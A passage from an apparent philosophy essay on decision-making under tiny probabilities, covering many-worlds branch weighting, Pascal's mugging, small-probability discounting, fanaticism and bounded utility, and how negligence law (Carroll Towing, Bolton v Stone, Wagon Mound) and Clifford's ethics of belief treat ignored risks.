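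However, a lower utility cannot express every concern about distribution. An agent with two branches of equal weight might prefer 10 points in both to 0 in both, but rank 10 in one and 0 in the other last. The weighted value of the unequal result is halfway between the values of the two equal ones, whatever utilities the agent assigns to 10 and 0, so it cannot be lower than both.

Wallace discusses the opposite preference, which Elga suggested in a seminar. A student prefers physics to history, but would most like to study physics in one branch and history in the other. Wallace says that the student in the history branch must then either want to switch, which breaks diachronic consistency, or regard "history, with a physicist in the other branch" as a different reward from plain history. Redefining rewards in this way would also handle the agent that hates inequality. It keeps the formula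 intact, but using it means granting Price's practical point, because the student now has a reason, which she would not have in a single world, to let a quantum measurement decide what she studies.

### When branching would change the choice

A person who wanted as many happy successors as possible would also have a reason to behave differently. If there were a definite number of successors, she would run needless measurements whenever things went well in order to increase it. Counting only the branches in which one survives is more dangerous.

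Price mentions quantum Russian roulette, in which a quantum event decides whether the player dies. Suppose going on living is worth 1,000 points, a prize adds 10, and death is worth 0. With a weight of 5/6 on survival, playing is worth 5/6 × 1,010, or about 842 points, so a player who averages by weight should decline. A player who considers only the survivors values the game at 1,010 and accepts. She would accept even if survival had a weight of one in a million, since some successor would still be alive with the prize.

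She might say that she will never experience the other branches, but people make wills and buy life insurance because they care about what happens after they die, and in most branches of that last game her family would be in mourning. Wallace's axioms also count against her, because they imply that anyone who prefers surviving in every branch to surviving in none must prefer a larger weight of survival to a smaller one. Kent thinks those axioms are optional and that it is coherent to care above all about one's best-off successor. Someone with that preference would stand in the radiation field as long as at least one successor walked out. Even on Kent's view, though, the preference is the player's own and does not follow from the physics of the many-worlds interpretation.

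Even if an agent weights each branch, an extreme outcome in a branch of tiny weight can still affect the decision. Kent points out that a branch with a weight of 10⁻²⁵ and a utility of −10³⁰ would lower the value of an act by 100,000. The same problem would arise in a single world if that outcome had a probability of 10⁻²⁵, so branching does not create it.

An agent can work out how confident it must be in branching before its choice changes. Suppose a treatment would bring a gain of 10 points with a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 20 with a weight of 0.1, so that it is worth 9 − 2 = 7 points. A patient who averages by weight should accept it whatever her credence in many worlds, even if she is certain of them. Another patient subtracts a further 100 points if one of his successors really will suffer for the benefit of the others. If his credence in many worlds is *c*, the treatment is worth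 7 − 100*c* points to him, and he should refuse it once *c* is above 0.07.

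## Rules for ignoring very small probabilities

In Kent's example, a branch of tiny weight could determine what the agent should do because its outcome was so bad. Many people think an agent should treat probabilities that small as zero. This policy, called small-probability discounting, would be easier to follow than the test for harmless neglect because the agent would not have to consider how much it could lose in the scenario it ignored.

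### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers usually motivate ignoring very small probabilities with Pascal's mugging, a story that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others discussed informally before Bostrom published a version in 2009. In the version in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), a stranger asks for a small amount of money and promises in return to use magic to give his victim a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension.

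Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that he will do it. Her expected gain is then 10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁸ = 1,000 happy days, worth far more than the money. If she doubts him more, he can promise more. In one of Yudkowsky's versions, the mugger claims to have powers from outside the Matrix and threatens to simulate and kill an enormous number of people.

She could answer that her credence should fall at least as fast as the promises grow. Robin Hanson supported this by arguing that the people in a very populous world cannot all control one another's fate, so it would be very surprising to meet someone who controls the fate of so many. But Kosonen points out that this argument is less persuasive when the mugger offers only to lengthen the victim's own life, since it is not so surprising for her to have a lot of influence over her own future.

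An agent that pays the mugger is fanatical. Fanaticism is the view that, for any probability *p* above zero and any finite utility *u*, there is a utility *U* large enough that a chance *p* of *U*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *u* for certain. A matching claim holds for harms. If there is no limit to how good or bad outcomes can be, anyone who maximises expected utility is fanatical, because the gamble has higher expected utility than *u* whenever *U* is above *u*/*p*.

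The problem arose long before the mugger, in a game that Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1713. In a simplified version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player 2ⁿ dollars if this takes *n* tosses. Each possible value of *n* adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 dollar to the expected payment, so the expected payment is infinite. Nicolaus thought that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play this "St Petersburg" game. His cousin Daniel answered that extra money is worth less to people who already have a lot of it, but the puzzle returns if the prize is something that may not lose value in this way, such as days of life.

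### What the rules tell an agent to ignore

Nicolaus Bernoulli's own solution was that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expectation. Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, revived this idea and called it "Nicolausian discounting". Under his rule, people reduce very small probabilities to zero, regardless of the utilities involved, and then maximise expected utility. He argues that without this rule, people can have a high probability of needlessly ending up poor and close to death.

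Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* illustrates the appeal of ignoring very small probabilities with two bets. One gives a 0.001 chance of winning 1,000,000 and otherwise loses 10, so its expected value is 990.01. The other pays 990 for certain. Someone who could take the first bet millions of times would do slightly better with it, but someone who can take it only once will almost certainly lose. Monton argues that people have only one life, so they cannot count on a rare win to make up for the losses.

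In 2014, Nicholas Smith proposed that agents may, but need not, ignore very small probabilities. His principle of rationally negligible probabilities is that, for any lottery in any decision problem, there is some ε above zero such that the agent can decide fully rationally without considering outcomes with a probability below ε. He compares this to the tolerance in a building plan. If a board should be 10.5 cm wide, give or take 2 mm, a board that is 1 mm off is no worse for the purpose.

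The principle permits less than it seems to. The value of ε can differ between lotteries, so for a lottery with finitely many outcomes, an ε smaller than every outcome's probability would satisfy the principle without letting the agent ignore anything. Kosonen notes that Smith thinks the threshold might not apply to such lotteries. Rethink Priorities adds that the comparison with building may beg the question. A carpenter can explain why 2 mm doesn't matter, but the two sides disagree about whether small probabilities matter.

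An agent that ignores some outcomes still has to make the remaining probabilities add up to 1. In the simplest version, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, the agent calculates expected utility assuming that one of the outcomes with a probability of at least *t* will happen. In the mugging, the only such outcome is that the victim loses her money, so she refuses to pay.

Another version, tail discounting, ignores an act's most extreme payoffs. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) defines a payoff as being in the right tail if the probability of getting that payoff or a better one is below ε, and in the left tail if the probability of getting that payoff or a worse one is below ε. The agent compares acts by their expected value given that the payoff is in neither tail, and uses the tails only to break ties.

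### Splitting a scenario into pieces

Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and the walker's credence that she is simulated is 0.01. That is 100 times the threshold, so she cannot ignore the hypothesis. But she can divide it into 1,000 equally likely variants, each with a different owner of the computer and a credence of 0.00001. Every variant is below the threshold, so if she discounts outcomes one at a time, she ends up ignoring the whole simulation hypothesis, although she has learned nothing new. If she then divides the ordinary world into 10,000 equally likely variants, each has a credence of 0.000099, and she has no outcomes left to base a decision on.

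Kosonen suggests counting two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. The thousand variants then count as one outcome if all the owners would treat the walker the same way. But suppose she would lose a slightly different amount with each owner, somewhere between 1,000 and 1,001 points. There are again 1,000 outcomes, all below the threshold, and she ignores a 1 per cent chance of losing at least 1,000 points because she doesn't know the exact amount. Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which the agent would ignore every outcome. If someone will live for a random length of time between 0 and 1 year, each exact length has a probability of zero.

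Tail discounting avoids this problem because it adds up the probabilities of all payoffs at least as extreme as a given one. The chance of losing 1,000 points or more is 0.01, so the walker ignores only the nine worst variants, which have a total probability of 0.00009.

However, reasons unrelated to the choice may now make a payoff too likely to ignore. Kosonen notes that someone who gives a non-negligible probability to going to Heaven already has a fair chance of a payoff as good as the one the mugger offers. The mugger's payoff is therefore not in the tail, and under this rule she should pay him. The same would be true of someone with a 1 per cent credence that simulators will give her a blissful afterlife. Kosonen considers versions based instead on how much an act would gain or lose compared with doing nothing, which makes the mugger's offer extreme again. But these versions sometimes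 recommend an act even though another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

### Where to put the threshold

The French naturalist Buffon put the threshold at 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. He thought reasonable people ignore that chance. Condorcet put the threshold at 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chances that a man of 47 and a man of 37 would die within a day. He thought nobody would worry about that difference. Monton would ignore the chance of getting 50 tails in a row, so his threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. According to Kosonen, Monton thinks people may reasonably choose different thresholds.

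None of these thresholds would let the walker ignore a copy with a probability of 0.001, or let Schwitzgebel ignore the possibility that he is dreaming, to which he gives a credence of 0.1 per cent. He gives less than one chance in a million to the possibility that aliens have put his brain in a vat. Buffon and Condorcet could ignore that possibility, but Monton might still have to take it into account. People who call duplication and simulation rare exceptions would need a much higher threshold, and would then have to ignore many ordinary dangers.

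The threshold also makes tiny differences in probability matter a great deal. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, then for any certain payoff, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough payoff is better. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this is almost as objectionable as accepting the same bet at 1 in 100,000. Just below the threshold, the agent makes the opposite mistake. It would not prefer a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives to a very slightly higher chance, just above the threshold, of creating one. A vague threshold might soften these results, but a huge payoff would still go from decisive to worthless over some range of probabilities.

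### Small risks that add up

Buffon chose a risk that people run every day, and small daily risks add up. Someone who applied Buffon's rule each morning would ignore an extra 1 in 20,000 risk of death that day, even if he took it for some trivial pleasure. If he did this every day for 30 years, he would have about a 42 per cent chance of dying from it.

The same thing can happen when many people each make one decision. Rethink Priorities describes a case from the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell in which an asteroid will kill everyone unless somebody stops it. A billion people can each reduce the risk by one in a billion at moderate cost. If they all ignore probabilities below 1 in 100 million, nobody acts. If a billion missiles each had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the asteroid, firing them all would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one hit.

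In reply to a related objection, Smith and Monton say that people should evaluate similar choices together. That would deal with the daily risk, and it seems natural for an agent whose copies all choose as it does. But Kosonen points out that when different people make the choices, whether someone should fire her missile depends on how many other people have one. She should not bother if hers is the only missile, but she should fire if there are a billion, even though her own missile is no more likely to hit.

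### Dominated options and Kosonen's repairs

Naive discounting can make an agent indifferent between two options when one is plainly better. For example, the agent would not prefer a free ticket with a tiny chance of winning a million dollars to no ticket. According to *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022), agents that exclude a scenario also become indifferent between a small risk of it and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same risk. They will also refuse any bet on the excluded scenario, however good the terms.

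Using the ignored outcomes to break ties solves the free-ticket case, but Kosonen shows that it doesn't work in general. Suppose the threshold is 3 per cent and the agent values each dollar equally.

| | 49% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance | 49% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Option B is never worse than option A and might be better. But A has only a 1 per cent chance of paying $100 and B a 2 per cent chance. Both are below 3 per cent, so the agent ignores them. A's 50 per cent chance of $10 is then divided by the remaining 99 per cent, which gives an expected value of $5.05. B's 49 per cent chance of $10 is divided by the remaining 98 per cent, which gives $5. The agent chooses A because it ignores the extra chance of $100 that makes B better.

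An agent could ignore unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes, and compare options two at a time. In Kosonen's example, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the agent ignores states with a probability below 2 per cent. Option A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2, option B always pays $10, and option C pays $1,000 on 1 and $1 on any other number.

When the agent compares A with B, the numbers 1 and 2 make the same difference, so they count as one state with a probability of 2 per cent. The agent keeps that state and prefers A, which is worth $20. When it compares B with C, only the number 1 stands out, with a probability of 1 per cent, so the agent ignores that state and prefers B. When it compares C with A, the numbers 1 and 2 count as separate states because C pays different amounts on them, so the agent ignores both and prefers C. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to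 A.

Two of Kosonen's versions, tail discounting and stochastic discounting, avoid these results. Stochastic discounting caps each act's payoffs at the highest level that the act has a non-negligible chance of reaching or exceeding, and limits losses in a similar way. In the table, both options have a 51 per cent chance of at least $10, and the cap is $10, so both are worth $5.10. The agent breaks the tie with ordinary expected value, which is $6 for A and $6.90 for B, and correctly chooses B.

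### Paying to lose a free choice

These repaired versions still fail when choices come one after another. To adapt an example of Kosonen's, suppose a woman uses stochastic discounting with a threshold of 2 per cent. She holds a ticket that has a 98 per cent chance of paying $1. Otherwise, a fair coin is tossed, and she either wins $1 or loses $1,000,000. Overall, she has a 99 per cent chance of winning $1 and a 1 per cent chance of the loss. She ignores the loss, so she values the ticket at $0.99.

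She also knows that, if it comes to the coin toss, someone will offer to cancel it for free. She would accept, because the loss would then have a probability of 1/2. With that offer in place, she has a 98 per cent chance of $1 and otherwise gets nothing, which is worth only $0.98 to her. She will therefore pay half a cent now to have the offer withdrawn. This payment removes a free chance to avoid losing a million dollars, and she could have kept the same ticket without paying by turning down both offers.

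She could resolve in advance to refuse the offer and keep her half cent. Kosonen thinks no reasonable view would recommend this, because when the time came she would have to choose an even chance of losing a million dollars over nothing. The example works as well with a larger loss.

Something similar could happen to a person who ignores the possibility of copies today because its probability is below her threshold. She might give up a free right to protect herself later, even though she knows she would want to use it if she learned that she had a copy.

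Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of Nicolausian discounting, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts much like the fanatical ones it was supposed to prevent or to cyclic preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context still leads to one of these two problems.

### The devil's 50,000 offers

Beckstead and Thomas think the difficulty goes beyond thresholds. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then keeps offering new exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange looks like an improvement. After 50,000 of them, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, and its owner dies that night.

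They show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive properties:

- Reckless: for any finite payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, there is some finite payoff such that that chance of it is better than the first payoff for certain.
- Timid: however strictly one defines a "slight" drop in probability, there is a case in which no increase in a finite payoff, however large, makes up for one.
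- Non-transitive: there are three prospects such that the first is better than the second and the second is better than the third, but the first is not better than the third.

The proof has the same structure as the devil's offers. If a theory is not timid, then for any payoff there is a larger one that is worth a slight drop in probability. A finite number of these drops can lower the probability from 1 to any positive level. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect in the series is better than the first, so the theory is reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical.

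Tail discounting is timid, because an agent that uses it must turn down one of the devil's offers, but the agent does so too late to help. With Buffon's threshold, an agent that values every year equally would accept about 9,200 exchanges, which leave it with a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving the night. With Monton's threshold, it would accept about 35,000 and have an even smaller chance.

Beckstead and Thomas also argue against timidity in general. Suppose a rescue device has a 10 per cent chance of being used, and would then save 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000, but the new device would fail in 1 per cent of uses and then save only 999. This seems an obvious improvement, as does a further change to a device that saves 100,000 when it works and 998 when it fails. After a thousand such changes, the device has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving a vast number of people,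 and saves no one when it fails. Someone who accepts each change must prefer the last device to the first, but a timid theory can rule out giving up a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people for a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number, however large.

### The case for accepting fanaticism

If timidity and circular preferences are both unacceptable, the only remaining option is fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson defended it in 2022, partly with an argument like the devil's. A second argument concerns things the agent cannot affect, and Kosonen's version of it is very similar to one of Wilkinson's.

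Suppose an agent can create one happy life for certain or take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of creating 11. In a distant galaxy that it cannot influence, there is a 10 per cent chance of no happy lives and a 9 per cent chance of each number from 1 to 10. The gamble pays off exactly when the distant galaxy has none. The chances for both places together are:

| Total happy lives | With the certain life | With the gamble |
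|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The gamble moves 1 per cent of the probability from the worst total to the best and changes nothing else, so it gives the better overall prospect. If what happens in the distant galaxy should not affect the choice, the gamble must also be better on its own. With more possible numbers in the distant galaxy, by the same reasoning, a one-in-a-million chance of about a million lives is better than one life for certain.

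Jeffrey Sanford Russell has shown that the two principles behind this argument conflict when prospects can have infinitely many outcomes. For example, two St Petersburg games, one here and one far away, might each create 2ⁿ happy lives. If we replace both with games that create one life fewer for each value of *n*, each replacement is worse than the original, so the pair should be worse too. But the coins can be chosen so that the two worse games together always create exactly as many lives as the two better ones. When the better games create 2 each, for instance, one of the worse games creates 1 and the other 3. Someone could keep the principle about distant galaxies for finite cases only, but Kosonen doubts there is a reason to accept it only there.

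Fanatics can also lose money for nothing, so they are no safer from exploitation than people who discount small probabilities. In another of her examples, a fanatic owns a ticket for a slightly improved St Petersburg game. The prize will be finite, and the fanatic values a fresh ticket for the ordinary game more than any finite prize. She knows that once she sees her prize, she will pay $100 to exchange it for a fresh ticket. She therefore pays $50 in advance to prevent the exchange, although she could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

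Beckstead and Thomas add that, on weak further assumptions, reckless agents become obsessed with infinity, meaning that they prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any certain finite payoff. If such an agent saw any chance that simulators with unlimited computers would reward her for ever, she would have to put that chance ahead of every finite good.

Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable because nobody can satisfy them in full generality. Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive because there are strong arguments on both sides.

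### Putting a limit on utility

An agent can avoid fanaticism without ignoring any probability if there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Formally, there is a number *M* such that every outcome has a utility between −*M* and *M*. Kosonen describes this as the orthodox position, because the standard axioms of expected utility theory imply it.

Suppose the mugger's victim values her money at 1 point and no two outcomes differ by more than a million points. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of the best possible outcome then adds at most 10⁻¹⁵ × 10⁶ = 10⁻⁹ points, which is less than the money is worth to her, so she keeps it. The mugger cannot raise this limit by promising more days.

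A limit also justifies a specific threshold. If an act is better by *D* points in the ordinary world, and worse by at most *R* points in any other scenario, then scenarios with a total probability below *D*/(*D* + *R*) cannot change which act is best. If *D* is 1 and *R* is a million, the threshold is about one in a million. It applies to the combined probability of all the ignored scenarios, so the walker cannot get around it by splitting them.

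The drawback is that, near the limit, enormous differences hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. One gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the limit, the first bet is better, because the extra second counts for more than all the extra years.

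The limit can even make an agent pay more attention to a far-fetched scenario. In another of their examples, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. They can either give everyone alive a modest benefit if the records are true or give a few people a similar benefit if the conspiracy is real. If the records are true, the world's value is already near the limit, so benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. Helping the few might therefore be better, even though the conspiracy is unlikely.

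The same could apply to an agent that seems to live in a splendid world but might be in a small, miserable simulation. If the agent takes the past and distant places into account, the value of what it does here also depends on how well things have gone in galaxies it will never visit.

Limits on value are easier to accept for some goods than for others. A selfish person might find that additional years of life eventually matter less. It is harder to believe that another person's torture matters less because many people are already suffering. A limit on how much suffering can matter would need to be high enough not to affect realistic choices, and a mugger's promises may then still outweigh the money.

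### When a credence is too vague to use

So far, the agent has known how small the probability is. In the St Petersburg game, it can calculate the chance of 50 tails exactly, but nobody can calculate the chance that a mugger comes from the Seventh Dimension. Rethink Priorities finds it easier to justify rounding down in the second case, because the agent's evidence is not precise enough to support a particular tiny number.

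When the evidence cannot distinguish two probabilities, an agent may treat them as equal when making decisions. For example, a weather forecaster may be able to distinguish a 10 per cent chance of rain from a 30 per cent chance, but not 11 per cent from 12. If an agent's evidence cannot distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero, the agent may use zero.

Monton gives an example of what goes wrong when people don't ignore very small probabilities. A mugger promises a billion dollars for a wallet containing one dollar, and the victim thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he will keep his word. But if she keeps the wallet, a second mugger might offer her two billion dollars for it. She should keep it if the chance of that is more than one in two billion. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to make this comparison, and there are countless similar possibilities.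 Monton thinks people should ignore them all.

This explains why the threshold is where it is, because the threshold depends on how precise the evidence is. It also allows expected utility theory to be correct at every probability, although people cannot apply the theory to the smallest ones. But it does not explain why the agent should choose zero. If the evidence allows any probability from 0 to 1 in 900 million, the agent could also choose 1 in 900 million.

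Rethink Priorities acknowledges this problem in a version of the asteroid case where the missile's exact chance of success is unknown. Underestimating the chance could kill everyone, while overestimating it would only waste a missile. It suggests acting on one of the higher values in the range. Rounding down seems more acceptable when an error in either direction could be equally serious, for instance because terrorists might steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

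That limits the defence. If the unknown possibilities count equally for and against an action, they roughly cancel, and rounding them to zero changes little. But if they count mainly on one side, as the threat to torture Dup does, the vagueness doesn't justify choosing the lowest value.

Another proposal is to ignore whatever one knows to be false, even if one's credence in it is slightly above zero. Kosonen objects that people can lose knowledge. Someone may know that she has not guessed all seven numbers in a lottery, then lose that knowledge when she learns that she has guessed at least five. If she foresees that she may change her mind in this way, others can exploit her much as they exploit the woman with the coin toss.

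### Hypotheses that anyone can make up

In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, David Thorstad criticises people who defend an unlikely claim about the far future by giving it a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1 per cent, and then relying on the size of the stakes. He argues that they need evidence for that probability.

Without that requirement, he says, anyone can play what he calls the naming game. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the reward might be infinite. A critic can name a god who punishes believers, or one who punishes all believers except those named Carol. Thorstad adds a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols for ever, and another in which a dictator called Carol tortures every living being. He would readily give the future with the carols a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed claims about the far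 future exclude one another, so they cannot all have more than a tiny probability.

Thorstad disputes the assumption that a hypothesis deserves a probability of 1 per cent unless someone refutes it. He does not propose another threshold or ask an agent to replace a small probability with zero, and even 10⁻¹⁰⁰ satisfies regularity. A fanatic could still invent a payoff large enough to outweigh 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so Thorstad's argument protects only people who limit the stakes or can find a rival hypothesis that cancels the first.

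Chappell, one of the people Thorstad criticises, replied in the comments that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so Thorstad cannot assume that his own starting point is justified and require everyone else to argue their way out of it. This seems fair as a point about debate, but a person deciding what to do still needs some reason for the probability she uses. Chappell also mentions house fires, which few people expect but many insure against. That example is favourable to him because insurers have records of house fires.

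The case for taking simulation seriously is weaker than the case for house fires but stronger than the case for Carol the dictator. Critics dispute the reasons that Bostrom, Thomas and Schwitzgebel give, but nobody can offer equally good reasons for hypotheses like the one about Carol. The vagueness of the estimates doesn't justify rounding down to zero either, because people who accept any figure from Schwitzgebel's 0.1 per cent upwards have a range that excludes zero. Godfrey-Smith might include zero in his own range, but that would be because he doubts the hypothesis itself, not because the probability is small.

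Both arguments apply much better to what the simulators might want. Suppose the walker has a credence of 1 per cent that she is simulated, and she meets a mugger who claims to own the computer. Her reasons for that credence don't support his claim or suggest that he will keep his promise. She can just as easily imagine an owner who punishes people for paying muggers. She can refuse to pay him and still adjust her savings slightly for the chance that the simulation ends early, because she has reasons besides his word to take that chance seriously.

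## When ignoring a scenario is negligent

The walker who refuses to pay the mugger has thought about his claim and found no good reason to act on it. A second woman might refuse because it never occurred to her that he could be telling the truth, and a third because she decided long ago that such things cannot happen. But if the scenario were real, and somebody else suffered because they ignored it, we would not blame the three women in the same way.

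### Three ways of leaving a scenario out

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute wrote as a pattern for state criminal laws, distinguishes recklessness from negligence. A person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligently when he should be aware of such a risk but is not. In both cases, his conduct must fall far below what one could expect of a reasonable or law-abiding person in his situation.

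Someone who never thinks of a scenario cannot consciously disregard it. She is at worst negligent, and only if she should have thought of it.

Someone who gives the scenario a probability of zero has thought of it but sees no risk in it. Under the Code, she would count as mistaken, and a mistake is a defence when it rules out the state of mind that an offence requires. A sincere belief that there is no risk rules out recklessness but not negligence, because the belief itself may be careless. The Code defines a reasonable belief as one that a person is "not reckless or negligent in holding".

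Someone who gives the scenario some probability and then sets it aside is aware of a risk. If she has a good reason, she has done nothing wrong. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state law based on the Code, notes that people may knowingly create even substantial risks for a proper purpose, as surgeons do. If she has no good reason, she is closer to reckless than negligent, because she was aware of the risk. The law usually treats recklessness as the worse fault. Under the Code, proof of recklessness is enough for an offence that requires only negligence, but not vice versa.

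The walker gave the copy scenario a credence of 0.001, worked out that it could not affect her choice, and took the umbrella. She was neither negligent nor reckless. She would have been reckless if she had known that the copy would lose 5,000 points if she took the umbrella, about five times the loss needed to change her decision, and had taken it anyway because the scenario seemed silly.

Civil courts use "negligence" more broadly, to mean a failure to take reasonable care, whether or not the person noticed the danger. If the defendant knew about the risk, the judge has to decide whether he had a good enough reason for not acting on it.

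### The price of a precaution

To win a negligence claim, an injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the harm was foreseeable, and that a reasonable precaution would have prevented it.

Negligence breaches a duty to other people. A walker who ignores the forecast and gets soaked has been imprudent, but she has not wronged anyone. It is less clear whether she wrongs anyone by ignoring a risk to her copy. Whatever one thinks about personal identity, the copy would feel its own pain and the walker would not. If her choice could hurt the copy, she has some reason to treat it as she would treat a neighbour. An egoist may not care about that, but indifference to the victim does not excuse negligence.

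In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit suggested how to decide which precautions are reasonable. In January 1944, six barges broke away from a pier in Manhattan. One, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee who should have been looking after it had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

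Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the gravity *L* of the injury if it does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if

*B* < *PL*.

Hand gave no figures, but suppose that keeping a bargee aboard costs $60 a day, and that each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100,000 accident that he could prevent. *PL* is then $100, so the owner should keep him aboard. If the chance were only 1 in 5,000, *PL* would be $20 and the owner could let him go ashore. The test for harmless neglect uses almost the same comparison. There, the burden is what the agent gives up by choosing the safer act if the strange scenario is false.

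The benefit of a precaution is limited to the harm it would have prevented. Hand did not blame the owner for the barges breaking loose, because the men who checked the ropes would have ignored the bargee's protests if he had been there. The owner could therefore recover the full cost of the collision, but only two thirds of the further loss from the sinking, because a bargee on board would have noticed the leak and called for help.

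By the same reasoning, Schwitzgebel was not negligent on his flight, because he could have taken no precaution against being in a short-lived simulation. Ignoring a scenario is not negligent when paying attention to it would not change what happens.

### A cricket ball and a burning harbour

The best-known English case on small risks is the House of Lords' *Bolton v Stone* (1951). A batsman hit a ball out of Cheetham Cricket Club's ground, and it injured Bessie Stone, who was standing on the road outside her house, almost 100 yards away. The top of the 7-foot fence was about 17 feet above the pitch because the ground sloped. Balls had reached the road about six times in roughly thirty years.

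Stone argued that even one such ball should have warned the club. Lord Porter answered that if a possibility of injury were always enough to prove negligence, nobody could safely drive a car or fly an aeroplane. The chance of a ball leaving the ground was small, and the chance of it also hitting somebody was much smaller. The Lords decided that the club had not been negligent, although it knew about the risk.

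The Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* shows that this decision did not permit people to ignore every small risk. In 1951, the engineers of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly let a lot of furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. It gathered around a wharf where men were welding, caught fire two days later and damaged two ships. Such oil is very hard to light on open water. The trial judge found that the ship's officers would have thought a fire possible only in very exceptional circumstances, and he rejected the negligence claim.

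The Privy Council reversed his decision on that claim. Lord Reid, who had also heard *Bolton v Stone*, explained that a reasonable person neglects a real but very small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of eliminating it. The ship's engineer had no such reason, because he could easily have stopped the spill, which was an offence and wasted money. Reid held that a defendant may ignore a possibility so far-fetched that no reasonable person would pay any attention to it, even when a precaution would cost nothing.

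In an earlier case about the same fire, the Privy Council had accepted that nobody could have foreseen it. The wharf's owners brought that case, and their own manager had allowed the welding to continue. If they had tried to prove that the ship's engineers should have foreseen a fire, the other side could have replied that the manager should have too, which would have defeated the owners' claim under the law at the time. The shipowners in the second case did not have this problem and could present stronger evidence that the risk was real. So a finding that a risk was unforeseeable may partly reflect what the parties had an interest in proving.

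Neither case sets a minimum probability. In a later House of Lords case reported in the Law Gazette, Lord Hoffmann and Lord Hobhouse held that "reasonably foreseeable" does not mean a fixed probability. A judge also has to consider how hard it would have been to avoid the risk. This approach conflicts with fixed thresholds like Buffon's.

Suppose the walker owns two equally good umbrellas and has some evidence that using the green one would hurt her copy. She loses nothing by using the other, so *B* is less than *PL* however small *P* is. She should use the other one even if the chance that the copy exists is one in a million. Without that evidence, using the other umbrella would be just as likely to hurt a copy, so she could use either.

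Reid's distinction between real and far-fetched risks is close to Schwitzgebel's distinction between doubts he has grounds for and bare possibilities. But Reid relied on what would occur to a reasonable person with the right knowledge and experience. That standard works for furnace oil because we can compare the defendant with competent engineers. It works less well for simulations, because many sensible people dismiss them without looking at the arguments, and their dismissal is no evidence that the arguments are bad.

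### The duty to inquire

Dismissing a possibility can be a fault. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician William Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea. He knows that the ship is old, was not well built, and has often needed repairs, and he wonders whether to pay for an expensive overhaul. He talks himself out of his doubts, the ship sails, and everyone on board drowns.

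In the Model Penal Code's terms, the shipowner would be reckless if he sent the ship out while he had doubts, because he would be aware of the risk. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe, so his fault is closer to negligence. If only his state of mind at that moment counted, he would have made himself less culpable by deceiving himself.

Clifford blocks this escape by condemning the belief itself. He holds that the shipowner had no right to hold it on the evidence he had, and would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Civil law differs on the last point, because without an injury there is nothing to compensate.

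Clifford condemns the shipowner's belief as well as the sailing, because he thinks the belief cannot be separated from the action. Even a man who is certain that his ship is sound can have it inspected. But in a passage that The Marginalian (2017) reproduces, Clifford argues that nobody who holds a strong belief on one side of a question, or even wants to hold one, can investigate it as fairly as someone who is really in doubt. The shipowner's belief therefore makes him less fit to carry out the inspection that would correct it.

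Clifford holds that nobody may ever believe something without enough evidence. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2022), he seems to count as evidence any experience or reasoning that helps to show whether the belief is true. A person who gives copies a probability of zero because they make her uncomfortable breaks this rule. The walker does not, because she has a reason for her 0.001 and does not pretend that it is zero.

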